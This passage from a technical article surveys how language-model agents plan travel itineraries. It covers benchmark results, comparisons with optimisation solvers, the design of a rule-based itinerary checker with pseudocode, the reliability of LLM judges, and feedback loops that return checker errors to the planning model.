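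GPT-5.6 had largely overcome the difficulty with scheduling. In 86.3% of its plans, every journey was possible and every visit met the rules on hours and length. This suggests that the main reason to use a solver is to catch the other 13.7%, which nobody can identify without checking, rather than that models can't schedule a day.

### Recognising impossible requests

On the 267 impossible requests, an agent had to refuse and give the right reason. GPT-5.6 did so in 97.0% of cases, Kimi K2.5 in 93.6%, and Qwen3-Next in only 23.2%.

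The task is easier than it sounds. Each request is impossible for one of three reasons, with 89 requests for each: the traveller names a hotel, sight or type of car that doesn't exist, no direct flight connects two of the cities, or the budget is too low for any plan. The instructions list all three reasons. An agent can find a missing hotel or flight with a single search. Only the budget cases require showing that every possible plan fails, and the agent can do this by adding up the cheapest options.

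None of the requests is impossible because of conflicting times, the problem in the four-sight example. There, each sight exists and is open, and any two fit in the same day, but proving that all four don't fit requires ruling out every order. Qi and colleagues mention conflicts over opening hours as a possible extension. Until someone tests such conflicts, the 97.0% result is little evidence of whether a model can replace a complete solver, which can prove that no plan exists.

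GPT-5.6 also made the opposite mistake of judging solvable requests impossible, an error the traveller may never discover. It misjudged whether a request was possible in 4.4% of all 800 tasks, or about 35. Only about eight of those errors were on impossible requests, so it must have misjudged about 27 of the solvable ones, or about 5%.

### What the traveller didn't say

Unstated needs were the main obstacle for GPT-5.6 and among the two most common failures for all 15 agents. The request names the type of traveller, and the instructions warn that plans will be scored on whether they suit that type, but the agent has to work out which facilities that type of traveller needs.

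For elderly travellers, for instance, a hotel passes if it has at least one of lifts, grab bars, medical contacts or special breakfasts. But the agent has to find a suitable hotel in every city where the party stays, and suitable attractions and cars where the list covers them. If it misses any of these, the task isn't completely solved.

Qi and colleagues drew up the lists themselves. They cite surveys and other studies to show that each type of traveller exists, but say that these sources don't establish the particular facilities listed. Some entries are odd, such as the requirement that a photographer's hire car come with "remote shooting support". The 53.7% failure rate therefore partly measures how well GPT-5.6's idea of a traveller's needs matches these lists. If the test ignored these needs, the model's score could be much higher, though no higher than 86.3%, because the other plans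 fail on timing.

Still, the problem is real, and a solver doesn't remove it, because someone first has to write "a hotel with a lift or grab bars in every city" as a constraint. A solver can then apply it as easily as a limit on the number of gardens. When the budget is tight, finding suitable hotels that the traveller can afford is also a search problem, and a solver would help with that. The failure rates don't separate plans that failed because the constraint was missed from plans that failed because the search was hard.

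### How far the *TREK* scores can be trusted

Using more computation didn't reliably produce better plans. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, while DeepSeek V3.2 used 270,000. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved 6.6% of the tasks, compared with 17.1% for Kimi K2.5. However, the two Kimi models are different versions, so the extra reasoning may not explain the gap.

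Each agent ran only once, so small differences in rank mean nothing, but GPT-5.6's lead is far too large to be chance. It scored 46.2%, with a 95% interval from 41.9% to 50.4%. Qi and colleagues call this score a lower bound on what was then possible, partly because they couldn't test Anthropic's Claude models, which the company doesn't offer where they ran the tests. Stronger models have come out since July, so the score is even more clearly a lower bound now.

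### Budgets without tools

Budgets look much harder to meet in *TravelEval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark with 1,150 requests for trips in ten Chinese cities. In the main experiment, seven models wrote plans without an agent's tools, and each kept within the budget in fewer than 40% of its plans. GPT-4o did so in 38.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31.1%, although Claude had the best results overall. GPT-5-chat was only slightly better than GPT-4o on a few measures. Prompting the model to reason step by step or criticise its own draft did not consistently improve results.

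For comparison, Chen and colleagues wrote two ordinary planning programs. One could exceed the budget moderately for a better trip, and it stayed within budget 62.7% of the time. The other treated the budget as a strict limit and reached 92.2%. Neither is an exact solver, so a fairly simple program was enough to beat every model at staying within budget.

GPT-5.6 overspent in only 5.3% of the *TREK* tasks. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that budget failures like those in *TravelEval* occur mostly in older models working without tools. A model with tools can add up a long list of prices with a program instead of doing it unaided.

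### Feasible but exhausting

*Trip+*, also from June 2026, tests 18 models in 153 conversations where the traveller's wishes change. The traveller sends 570 messages in total, and after each one the model has to write or revise a plan, ask a question, or explain that no plan can work.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the best plans, scoring 0.88 out of 1 for feasibility and 0.90 for hard constraints. It scored at least 0.95 on each of the requirements for dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.81 to 0.84 on those for restaurants, transport and attractions. These are harder to meet because each one affects the timetable.

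The model's scores also fell as requests accumulated. In conversations where the traveller's needs changed step by step, its score for keeping to earlier requests had dropped to 0.71 by the fourth message. When bad weather or a closure forced a change, it scored 0.90 for detecting that the plan needed revision but only 0.60 for meeting the new conditions. In the longest type of conversation, an ambiguous third message brought that score down to 0.41. A solver continues to apply earlier requests because each constraint stays in the problem until someone removes it.

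Even feasible plans scored poorly for comfort. Gemini scored 0.39 for pace, and 99% of its valid plans had some problem of this kind, such as a crowded day or too little rest. The highest score for the traveller's overall experience was 0.52, by GPT-5.4. These experience scores need caution because they are median ratings from four language models playing the traveller, and no people took the trips. The 99% figure may also reflect the strictness of the standard as much as the quality of the plans.

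If the complaint is fair, an ordinary optimiser could make things worse. A solver that maximises the total score fills whatever time is left, as in the tight plan A, B, C. It would need a required rest period or a limit on the number of stops to produce an easier day.

### Models against optimisers

None of these tests measures how close a feasible plan comes to the best one, but *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does so for the orienteering problem. Each problem had 10 to 100 places with scores from 1 to 10, and a distance limit of roughly half to two-thirds the length of a simple route through all of them. The places had no opening hours, and the route didn't have to return to its start. The model read the coordinates as text and had to write out a route.

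The gaps below are averages over the feasible answers only. They show how far the collected score fell below that of a specialised genetic algorithm, a method that improves solutions by combining and varying them. The ready-made models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Feasible answers | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 55.2% |
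| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 34.6% |
| o1 | 31% | 40.9% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a solver's answers | 54% | 2.32% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 92% | 4.25% |
| The same, keeping the best of eight answers | 100% | 1.85% |

GPT-4o's gap of 55% means its feasible routes collected less than half of what was available. The fast local search in the previous section had an average gap of about 3% on problems that also had opening hours. Of the ready-made models in the table, GPT-4o mini had the most feasible answers and the largest gap. Short routes would produce this pattern, since a route that stops early can't break the distance limit but collects less.

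OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, weren't more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 got stuck several times in a long chain of reasoning about the related travelling salesman problem, without reaching a good route. That result dates from early 2025, and GPT-5.6's timetables in *TREK* suggest that newer models would do better. But *TREK* only tests whether a plan is acceptable, so it can't show how much of the gap has closed.

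### Why a model trained on good routes goes slightly too far

The last three rows of the table concern Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Jiang and colleagues first trained it to imitate a solver. They generated 500,000 orienteering problems, had the genetic algorithm solve them, and trained the model to write the solver's answer when given the problem. The training minimises

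$$L = -\sum_{i} \log \Pr\left(y_i \mid \text{problem},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the solver's answer. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token that the solver's answer contains.

After this training the gap was only 2.32%, but almost half of the answers were infeasible. Most of these exceeded the distance limit only slightly. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour "over-greedy" because the model collects slightly more than the limit allows.

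The formula helps explain this, because it doesn't include the distance limit. The problem states the limit and the example routes respect it, but nothing in the training penalises a route for being too long. A wrong stop gets the same penalty whether it makes the route 1% shorter or 1% longer than allowed. Good routes also tend to use nearly all of the available distance, since any left over might have been enough to reach another place. The model therefore imitates routes close to the limit, where a small error is often enough to exceed it. And because it writes one stop after another, it can't drop an earlier stop when the distance runs out.

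Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to a problem and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For orienteering the reward is

$$R = 0.2\,f + 0.1\,c_1 + 0.2\,c_2 + 0.5\,c_3 + \frac{\text{score}}{\text{best score}}.$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a program can read the route from the answer, $c_1$ is 1 if the route starts in the right place, $c_2$ is 1 if it visits no place twice, and $c_3$ is 1 if it stays within the distance limit. Each is 0 otherwise.

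Suppose the best possible score is 50. A route that scores 48 and stays within the limit gets a reward of 1.96, while one that scores 51 by going 1% over the limit gets 1.52. The imitation loss could favor either route, depending on how closely each resembled the solver's, but the reward favors the shorter one.

This raised the share of feasible answers from 54% to 92% with at most 3,200 more problems, but the average gap also rose, from 2.32% to 4.25%. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of that increase to problems the model had previously failed, which now counted towards the average. The new routes also left more of the allowed distance unused, which probably reduced the points they earned.

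To reach 100%, they had the model write eight answers to each problem, discarded any that broke a rule, and kept the one with the highest score. This reduced the gap to 1.85%, but the model doesn't work alone in this last step, because a checker has to measure each route and reject those that are too long.

The trained model still did well on problems with 70 to 100 places, with a gap of 2.1%, compared with 13.8% for Tsiligirides' method from 1984 and 8.0% for an ant colony method. But it learned from an existing solver, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that simple traditional methods are still more efficient. Adding opening hours would change the problem, and the model would probably need new examples from a solver that could handle them.

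### Order within a day and across days

*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured route lengths in two- to four-day trips in Philadelphia. It was published in March 2026 but tested older models, the newest being o1. A program compared each plan's total travel distance with that of the shortest arrangement of the same places. This comparison measures only how well the model arranged the sights it chose, whereas the optimality gap used elsewhere also reflects the choice of sights.

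| | GPT-4o | o1 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a short route | 38.0% too long | 24.0% | – |
| Request for a short route | 28.5% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Also given suitable places, grouped by location | 15.2% | 7.5% | – |

The simple program filtered the places by the traveller's preferences, then repeatedly chose nearby ones. When asked for a short route, o1 only matched this program. GPT-4o's plans were 28.5% too long over the whole trip but only 11.1% too long within each day, which means that much of the extra length came from putting sights on the wrong days. Ye and Lin likewise complain that models put sights from distant districts on the same day.

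Asking o1 for a short route cut its excess distance from 24.0% to 9.1%, even when the prompt didn't describe the groups of nearby places. This result doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such a request helps little without those descriptions. However, the share of o1's plans that passed the tests of completeness and preferences fell from 18% to 4%. Each condition had 100 plans, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain. A program that filters by preference first and arranges the places afterwards doesn't face this trade-off, and the simple one met every preference.

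### An agent may call a solver itself

"Without a solver" is a test condition that may not apply to a model in ordinary use. *TREK* gives its agents search tools and a travel-time calculator but no way to run code. An agent that can run code can write a small optimiser during a task or call an existing one.

Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gave feasible routes for 50% of the orienteering problems when it answered directly, with a gap of 46.1%. When the same model was made to write programs that searched for a route, it reached 93% and a gap of 24.5%. The programs were still poor by the standards of operations research, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to settings that need expert tuning. Calling an established solver, instead of having the model write its own search methods, might have reduced the gap further.

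An agent that can run code won't necessarily use it well. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, with a Claude 4.6 model on *TravelEval*. It stayed within budget in 57% of its plans, well above the models without tools, but in only 28% on the hardest requests. Only 2.4% of its visits fell outside opening hours. Yet its routes differed from the shortest ones by 28% on average, an error that even a basic route optimiser would have reduced. Someone who relies on such an agent needs to know whether it ran a solver for their trip, and they usually can't tell from the finished itinerary.

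## Building a checker for a finished itinerary

A traveller can have a program check an itinerary without knowing how an agent produced it. The program needs the plan, the request and data about the places, and it works the same way whether a model or a person wrote the plan.

### The procedure in order

The checker first needs the itinerary as an ordered list of stops, each with a name, a length of stay and, if the plan gives one, a start time. The safest way to get this list is to make the planning model write in a fixed format. *WorldTravel* accepts only JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and Ye and Lin also have the model write JSON. Their program recovers the longest valid part of the output, checks the fields, the number of days and the order of the times, and sends any errors back to the model for repair.

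Next, the checker matches each stop to a record with its opening hours, price and location. Many stops have no matching record. Wang and colleagues found that up to 51% of the places a model chose weren't in the data it had been given. In *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared each flight number, time and name in a plan with a database. On complex requests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only 69% of these details right.

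Then the checker simulates the day with the recursion from the first section, extended to use what the plan itself states. Let $\ell_k$ be the stay that the plan gives for stop $k$, $p_k$ the start time it states, and $\beta$ an optional safety margin. The arrival time $a$ and the start of the visit $s$ are

$$a_{k+1} = s_k + \ell_k + t_{k,k+1} + \beta, \qquad s_{k+1} = \max\left(a_{k+1},\; o_{k+1},\; p_{k+1}\right).$$

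The visitor now also waits if the plan tells them to go in later. The remaining tests are comparisons:

```
check(plan, request, records, margin):
    errors = [];  seen = [];  cost = 0
    now = request.day_start;  here = hotel
    for stop in plan:
        site = records.find(stop.name, request.date)
        if no site:                    add "no record" and stop
        if site in seen:               add "visited twice"
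        start = max(now + travel(here, site) + margin, site.opens)
        if start > stop.start:         add "stated time impossible"
        start = max(start, stop.start)
        if start > site.last_entry:    add "after last entry"
        if stop.stay < site.min_stay:  add "visit too short"
        now = start + stop.stay;  here = site
        cost = cost + site.price;  add site to seen
    if now + travel(here, hotel) + margin > request.day_end:

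add "back too late"
    if cost > request.budget:          add "over budget"
    if a required sight is not in seen: add "required sight missing"
    return errors
```

An empty list means the plan passes. If the plan gives no start time for a stop, the program skips the two lines that use it. After most errors, it continues as if the visitor had got in, so it can also find later mistakes.

The draft A, C, B fails because the visitor reaches B at 13:15, after the last entry at 13:00. With the plan D, B, C, the visitor reaches D at 09:15, B at 10:30 and C at 11:50, and is back at the hotel at 13:50. This plan passes, but its score of 22 is 18.5% below the best plan's, a gap that can only be found by comparing the two.

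### How a verdict goes wrong

A checker gives a false pass when it accepts a plan that the traveller can't carry out, and a false rejection when it rejects a plan that would have worked. Even a sound checker can give false passes, because soundness covers only the stated constraints and the recorded data.

Errors can first enter at the structuring step. If the plan arrives as prose, a language model usually has to convert it, and the model may tidy the plan in the process. For example, it might list the draft A, C, B as A, B, C. The checker would then correctly pass A, B, C, although the traveller would receive A, C, B. Xu and colleagues had two models extract facts from 1,000 web documents, and at least 96.8% of the numbers matched their records. If a model misread 3.2% of numbers independently, about a third of plans containing twelve times would have at least one wrong. Itineraries are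 tidier than web pages, so the real figure is probably lower.

A fixed format avoids this conversion, but the checker then rejects some answers for not following the format. In *VeriTrip*, between 49% and 77% of the answers to complex requests were valid JSON, depending on the model. Software can force a model to write valid JSON, but that doesn't make the content right. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) describes a system that turns travel requests into structured data. With forcing, all of the system's output was valid and 92.0% was exactly right, compared with 91.2% exactly right without forcing.

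Records also go out of date. *DuMapper* (2024), on checking map data with street photographs, cites a figure of 74.5% for the share of places on Baidu Maps whose details changed in 2020. That was an unusual year, and not every change concerned opening hours. Still, a checker should look up the hours for the date of the trip and report "unknown" instead of passing the stop when the record is old.

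Wrong travel times are a more ordinary source of false passes. The checker passed the best plan because its table gave 15 minutes for the walk from A to B. If the walk takes 25 minutes, a visitor following the plan reaches B at 11:15 and C at 12:35, five minutes after the last entry.

Finally, a rule may be missing or wrong. *VeriTrip* describes a budget test that checks whether a trip costs more than $2,000, but the printed code accepts any total up to 1.5 times the budget, or $3,000. Some tolerance may be deliberate, since prices change, but a traveller with $2,000 couldn't pay for a $3,000 trip.

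A rule can also be stricter than the traveller needs. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests plans for groups, and by far the most common error is leaving out a journey within a city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 of these journeys in 1,950 plans, or more than 20 per plan. Many of these plans may still be possible, but a checker that requires the plan to list every journey, even a walk, rejects them all. A checker that works out the missing journeys itself can find which plans are possible.

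### Buffers, sampled travel times and what they cost

The simplest protection against optimistic travel times is to add the margin $\beta$ to every journey, including the last. In the example, the best plan fails with a margin of only two minutes, because the three margins added before C total six minutes and the plan has five to spare.

| Margin per journey | Best plan that passes | Score | Loss |
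|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 min | A, B, C | 27 | – |
| 2–11 min | A, C, D | 24 | 11% |
| 12–21 min | A, B, D | 23 | 15% |

A fixed margin treats every journey as late, which is too cautious for a day with many stops, where some delays cancel out. Guastalla, Côté and Aringhieri (2026), in *The Stochastic Team Orienteering Problem*, treat each travel time as random, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and require each route to finish on time with probability $\alpha$. If the times are independent and follow a normal distribution, this means

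$$\sum \mu_{ij} + q_\alpha \sqrt{\sum \sigma_{ij}^2} \;\le\; T_{\max},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the time allowed and $q_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a probability of 95%. The second term is the buffer, and it grows with the square root of the number of journeys.

The same formula works for the arrival at C. The three journeys before it take 55 minutes on average, and the visitor has 60 minutes for them, which leaves a buffer of five. If each journey has a standard deviation of five minutes, meeting the 95% standard needs a buffer of 14 minutes, so the plan fails. The visitor has about a 72% chance of getting into C. The plan A, C, D meets the 95% standard easily.

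The formula assumes that delays are unrelated, but rain or a strike slows every journey. If all three journeys ran late together, the chance of getting into C would fall to about 63%. The formula also leaves out waiting, which can absorb a delay. Sampling deals with both problems. The checker draws a set of travel times, simulates the day, repeats this about 1,000 times and reports the share of days that worked. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) uses 1,000 samples this way to set delivery windows that a driver will keep 95% of the time. When the method also chose the route, reliability improved but total travel time rose.

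Whether the reliable plan is better depends on how much the tourist loses when a plan fails. Guastalla and colleagues give a route that runs late a score of zero, so A, B, C has an expected score of 0.72 × 27, or about 19, against 24 for A, C, D. But a tourist turned away at C has already seen A and B, and counting those visits raises the expected score of A, B, C to 24.5. The tourist could also go on to D, which is 20 minutes away and admits visitors until 14:00, and this raises it to 25.9. A checker that requires 95% reliability would therefore reject the plan with the higher expected score. That strict standard is right for a flight home but may not be for a museum with another one nearby. *Dynamic Stochastic Orienteering Problems for Risk-Aware Applications* (2012) proposed a criterion that lets each user choose how much risk to accept.

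Checking a plan's reliability takes little computation, but finding the best reliable plan is harder than solving the ordinary problem. Within 20 minutes, Guastalla and colleagues' exact method solved about 75% of test problems with 21 to 33 places and about 30% of those with about 100. None of these problems included opening hours.

### *WorldTravel*'s checks and what they found

*WorldTravel*, from February 2026, publishes its full set of tests. An agent plans a day in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona or Florence from about 2,000 imitation web pages, and five functions then check the plan.

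| Test | A plan passes if | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Visit length | The stay is at least the required minimum | Hard |
| Entry time | The visit starts within the target time or period | Hard |
| Early arrival | The traveller arrives a set number of minutes before the start | Hard |
| Price | The stated cost exactly equals the expected cost | Soft |
| Presence | The right place, such as the hotel, is in the plan | Soft |

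None of these functions takes a travel time as input, although the benchmark's list of constraints includes one on the journey between stops. The early-arrival test presumably uses the arrival time stated in the plan. In one Berlin task, a family has to enter the Berlin Story Bunker at 14:00, stay at least four hours, and reach the cathedral by 18:15 for an 18:30 entry. This schedule is feasible only if the ride takes 15 minutes or less. If the agent writes that the ride takes ten minutes, the published tests pass the plan whatever time the website's travel table gives.

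The entry-time test has the opposite weakness, since it would fail a good plan if the annotators had missed another workable timetable. For the same task, it compares the plan with an answer key that requires entry to the DDR Museum at exactly 10:00. The annotators block other slots so that no other timetable works, and a second annotator solves each task independently.

The best model, GPT-5.2, produced a feasible plan for 32.7% of the 150 tasks when it received the pages as text and 19.3% when it received screenshots. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.3% and 14.0%. Five people who tried a sample of 30 tasks scored 77.9%. These models date from late 2025, so current models may score differently.

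With text pages, GPT-5.2 got every entry time right in 51 tasks, and 49 of those plans were feasible overall. On the 30 tasks with the most fixed entry times, its success rate stayed at 36.7% even when the team gave it all the hours, stays and journey times as clean data, so reading the pages wasn't the main difficulty.

The share of feasible itineraries also fell quickly as the number of hard constraints grew, from an average of 36.3% with six or seven to 3.4% with ten or eleven. If models broke each constraint independently at a constant rate, the second figure would be about 19%. The steeper fall is consistent with one badly chosen entry time causing violations at several later stops.

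### Rules and model judges

A rule-based checker can test only what someone has written as a rule, so it can't assess "nothing too crowded" or "my father tires easily" until someone turns these into limits on visitor numbers or walking time. A language model used as a judge can read the plan and the request and give an opinion on anything, including requirements nobody has formalised.

Such opinions are unreliable even when the model has the relevant facts. In one case from *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with map data, the traveller wanted places open by 09:00. The agent looked up Selfridges twice, found that it opened at 10:00, repeated that time in its explanation, and still included the shop in a plan it labelled feasible. Code that compared the opening time with the traveller's limit would have caught the error.

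Most evidence on model judges comes from fields other than travel. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of medical agents. A rule-based checker found 71% of them, a majority vote of model judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. If the two methods had missed faults independently, together they would have missed about 4%, close to the actual 3%. The rules and the judges therefore missed largely different faults, which is a good reason to use both.

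Adding more judges helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a specialised judging model had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

LLM judges sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that passed a table row because it contained the main facts, although required fields were missing. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected an answer that described a safeguard without calling it one. For the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. Accepting a wrong answer is the more serious error in travel, since a false rejection usually means only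 another attempt or a slightly worse day.

How likely a passing plan is to be feasible also depends on the planner. Suppose a judge rejects 87% of infeasible plans and passes every feasible one. If a third of the planner's plans are feasible, as with GPT-5.2 on *WorldTravel*, about 21% of the plans that pass are infeasible. If 86% are feasible, only 2% of the plans that pass are infeasible.

It seems best to have rules check anything that involves times, prices or records, and to ask judges narrow questions about the rest, such as whether a museum's page mentions a lift. A rule can then use the answer.

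### Testing the checker

A checker needs some test plans that are known to be good and others altered so that each breaks exactly one rule. In the example, A, B, C and A, C, D are good plans, and the checker must accept both. The first six alterations below start from A, B, C with its full timetable.

| Alteration | What the checker should report |
|---|---|
| Swap B and C, with no stated times | B after last entry |
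| Stay at C until 14:35 | Back at 15:05, too late |
| Cut the visit to B to 45 minutes | Visit too short |
| State that B starts at 11:00 | Impossible, since the visitor arrives at 11:05 |
| Set the budget one euro below the total | Over budget |
| Add D to the required sights | Required sight missing |
| Visit B, D, C instead | C after last entry |

The last plan tests the waiting rule. The visitor reaches B at 09:25, waits until 10:00 and arrives at C at 12:35. A checker that left out the wait would calculate an arrival at C at 12:00 and pass the plan. It is also useful to test the boundary, since a visit to C that starts at 12:30 should pass and one that starts at 12:31 should fail.

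The parts of the checker that are ordinary code need only one test per rule and boundary, because code gives the same answer every time. A language model that structures the plan needs many more tests. Even if it makes no mistakes in 30 plans, its true error rate could be almost 10%.

Running the checker on plans known to be good shows which rules are too strict. Qi and colleagues found that their minimum visit lengths would have failed 26% of the timed visits in their own approved plans, so they capped the minimum at an hour. This removed the false rejections, but the checker now accepts a one-hour visit to a museum that needs three hours.

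The test set should include itineraries that models actually wrote, with a person's verdict on each, as well as tidy test plans, because a rule that works on tidy plans may be too strict for real ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests ways of finding faults in agents' work, includes a rule that caught all 50 planted faults of one type and raised no false alarms on clean runs. On runs by real agents, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the study's own checker had passed. Some of those 27 runs may have had real faults, but a rule that flags more than half of the runs that passed is probably too strict.

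A checker can also be tested by comparing its verdicts with those of a second checker. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) used a modified version of the *TravelPlanner* checker, then submitted its plans to the benchmark's official server and found that the verdicts agreed. *Iti-Validator* (2025), by contrast, reports that its rules corrected 100% of the timing conflicts they detected, a figure that doesn't count any conflicts they missed. Even two independent checkers will agree on a wrong opening time if both read it from the same record. To find such errors, someone has to check a sample of the records with the museums.

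## Returning errors to the model until the plan passes

The simplest way to use a checker's list of errors is to send it back to the model that wrote the plan and ask for a new plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* generalizes this into a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a set of critics tests each plan. Most critics are programs that each check one kind of rule, such as the budget or the opening hours. A language model can also serve as a critic, but only for style and preferences, so the loop is sound if the programs are. If any critic finds a fault, a controller combines the critics' messages into a new prompt and the model writes another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic that checks a hard constraint, or after a set number of rounds.

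### Three repairs for one error

The checker returns one message for the draft A, C, B: the visitor reaches B at 13:15, which is 15 minutes after the last entry. The model could repair the plan in at least three ways.

| Repair | New plan | Back at hotel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop B | A, C | 13:25 | 19 |
| Replace B with D | A, C, D | 14:15 | 24 |
| Swap B and C | A, B, C | 14:25 | 27 |

All three plans pass, so a loop that stops at the first pass can end with a score of 19, which is 30% below the best. Dropping B is also the safest repair, because removing a stop doesn't make the visitor late anywhere else. The error message doesn't indicate which repairs are better, because it only describes what is wrong with one plan.

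### Results on *TravelPlanner*

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* tested the loop on 180 *TravelPlanner* requests. The prompt listed the flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model didn't have to search for them. Format critics ran first, followed by critics for common sense and hard constraints. The controller returned every error they found to the model. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%.

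Two papers from the same group soon repeated the test with newer models. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | One attempt | Loop of up to ten rounds | Ten separate guesses, at most |
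|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% | 37% |
| o1-mini | 1.7% | 41.1% | 15% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 65.0% | 65% |

The last column is a rough test of whether the error messages helped. If a model solves a share $p$ of the requests in one attempt, ten fresh attempts would solve at most $1-(1-p)^{10}$ of them. The true share would be lower, since some requests are surely harder than others. o1-mini did far better than fresh attempts could explain, so the messages must have helped it. o1-preview matched the maximum, which suggests that they helped it too. The other three results could mean that the messages helped little, or that those models could not solve some requests in any number of attempts.

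The loop cost $432 with o1-preview, compared with $68 for single attempts. But it produced 117 working plans instead of 18, so the cost per working plan was about the same, at just under $4.

The critics in these tests were the benchmark's own scoring rules, so any plan that passed them automatically counted as a success. A planner for real travellers has no such complete list of rules. *LLMs for Human Mobility* also points out that the benchmark's requests are simplified and include little about travellers' preferences.

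### What to put in the message

A critic can return a bare "no, try again", the first error, all the errors, or a suggested fix. A useful fix for the draft would be "visit B before C", but to find it the critic has to search for a better order, which is part of what a solver does.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the simpler kinds of message. GPT-4 was given 100 problems of each of four types and up to 15 rounds, with a sound program checking its answers. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour points so that no two linked points have the same colour. Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the meaningful names replaced.

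| Correct answers (%) | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 guesses, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and checking them soundly. This fits three of the tasks but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the result from 60% to 87%. On scheduling meetings, Gundawar and colleagues found that telling the model only whether its plan passed worked consistently worse than giving full feedback, while reporting only the first error worked about as well as listing them all.

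Reporting only the first error is especially useful for a timetable. One visit that runs too long can make the traveller late for the next four, and a list of four late arrivals wouldn't show their common cause. The same message can still include errors with separate causes, such as going over budget.

The controller can also remove options that can't work. If a flat requires a minimum stay of seven nights and the traveller needs only five, no plan that includes it will pass. When Gundawar and colleagues deleted such lodgings from later prompts, GPT-4o's success rate on *TravelPlanner* rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o mini's success rate barely changed.

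*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) goes further and filters the options before each choice, so the model sees only those that meet every rule so far. This prevents many errors, but the filter doesn't look ahead. In the four-sight example, both B and C are possible after A. If the model picks C, the filter removes B, and the best plan left is A, C, D, with a score of 24.

### Cycling, and plans the model never proposes

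A repair can break a rule that the previous plan met. Suppose the model responds to the message about B by moving B to the front. The visitor waits for B to open at 10:00, leaves at 11:00 and reaches A at 11:15, 75 minutes after A's last entry. The model is then told that A is too late, so it puts A first and moves B back to the end, which restores the original draft. Fixing a budget error can cause the same problem, since a cheaper hotel may be further away and make the journeys too long.

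Gundawar and colleagues' basic loop can get stuck repeating earlier plans because each prompt contains only the latest plan and its errors, and they set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. The same prompt then nearly always gets the same answer, so once the model returns to an earlier plan, the loop can cycle through the same plans until it reaches its limit on rounds. Adding earlier failed plans to the prompt improved results on meeting scheduling, with little further gain beyond ten plans. A program can also compare each new plan with the earlier ones and prompt the model for a different plan if it finds a match.

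Even without cycles, a loop with a sound checker can miss a valid plan, because the checker only tests the plans it receives. If the model never proposes A, B, C, the loop never finds it, so running out of rounds doesn't show that a request is impossible. On trips through ten cities, o1-preview solved 4% of the requests in one attempt and 15.5% after four rounds. Valmeekam and colleagues stopped there because the bill had reached $535.

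*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) can search for more information as well as revise the plan. Its checker classifies a plan as valid or invalid, or finds that no plan can work with the information collected so far. In that last case, another agent works out what is missing and starts a new search. For example, if no lodging in the chosen cities offers a private room and accepts young children, the agent suggests looking in another city. Plain agents often don't search again. Xu and colleagues describe some that put a wrong detail into the plan instead.

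Choi and colleagues tested the system on *TravelPlanner* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to find its own flights and hotels. With no checks, 20.6% of the plans met every constraint. One check raised this to 29.4% and three raised it to 31.1%, but further checks hardly helped. Up to five rounds of new searches then raised it to 44.4%. Many of the plans that still failed after the checks had evidently lacked information that rewriting could not supply.

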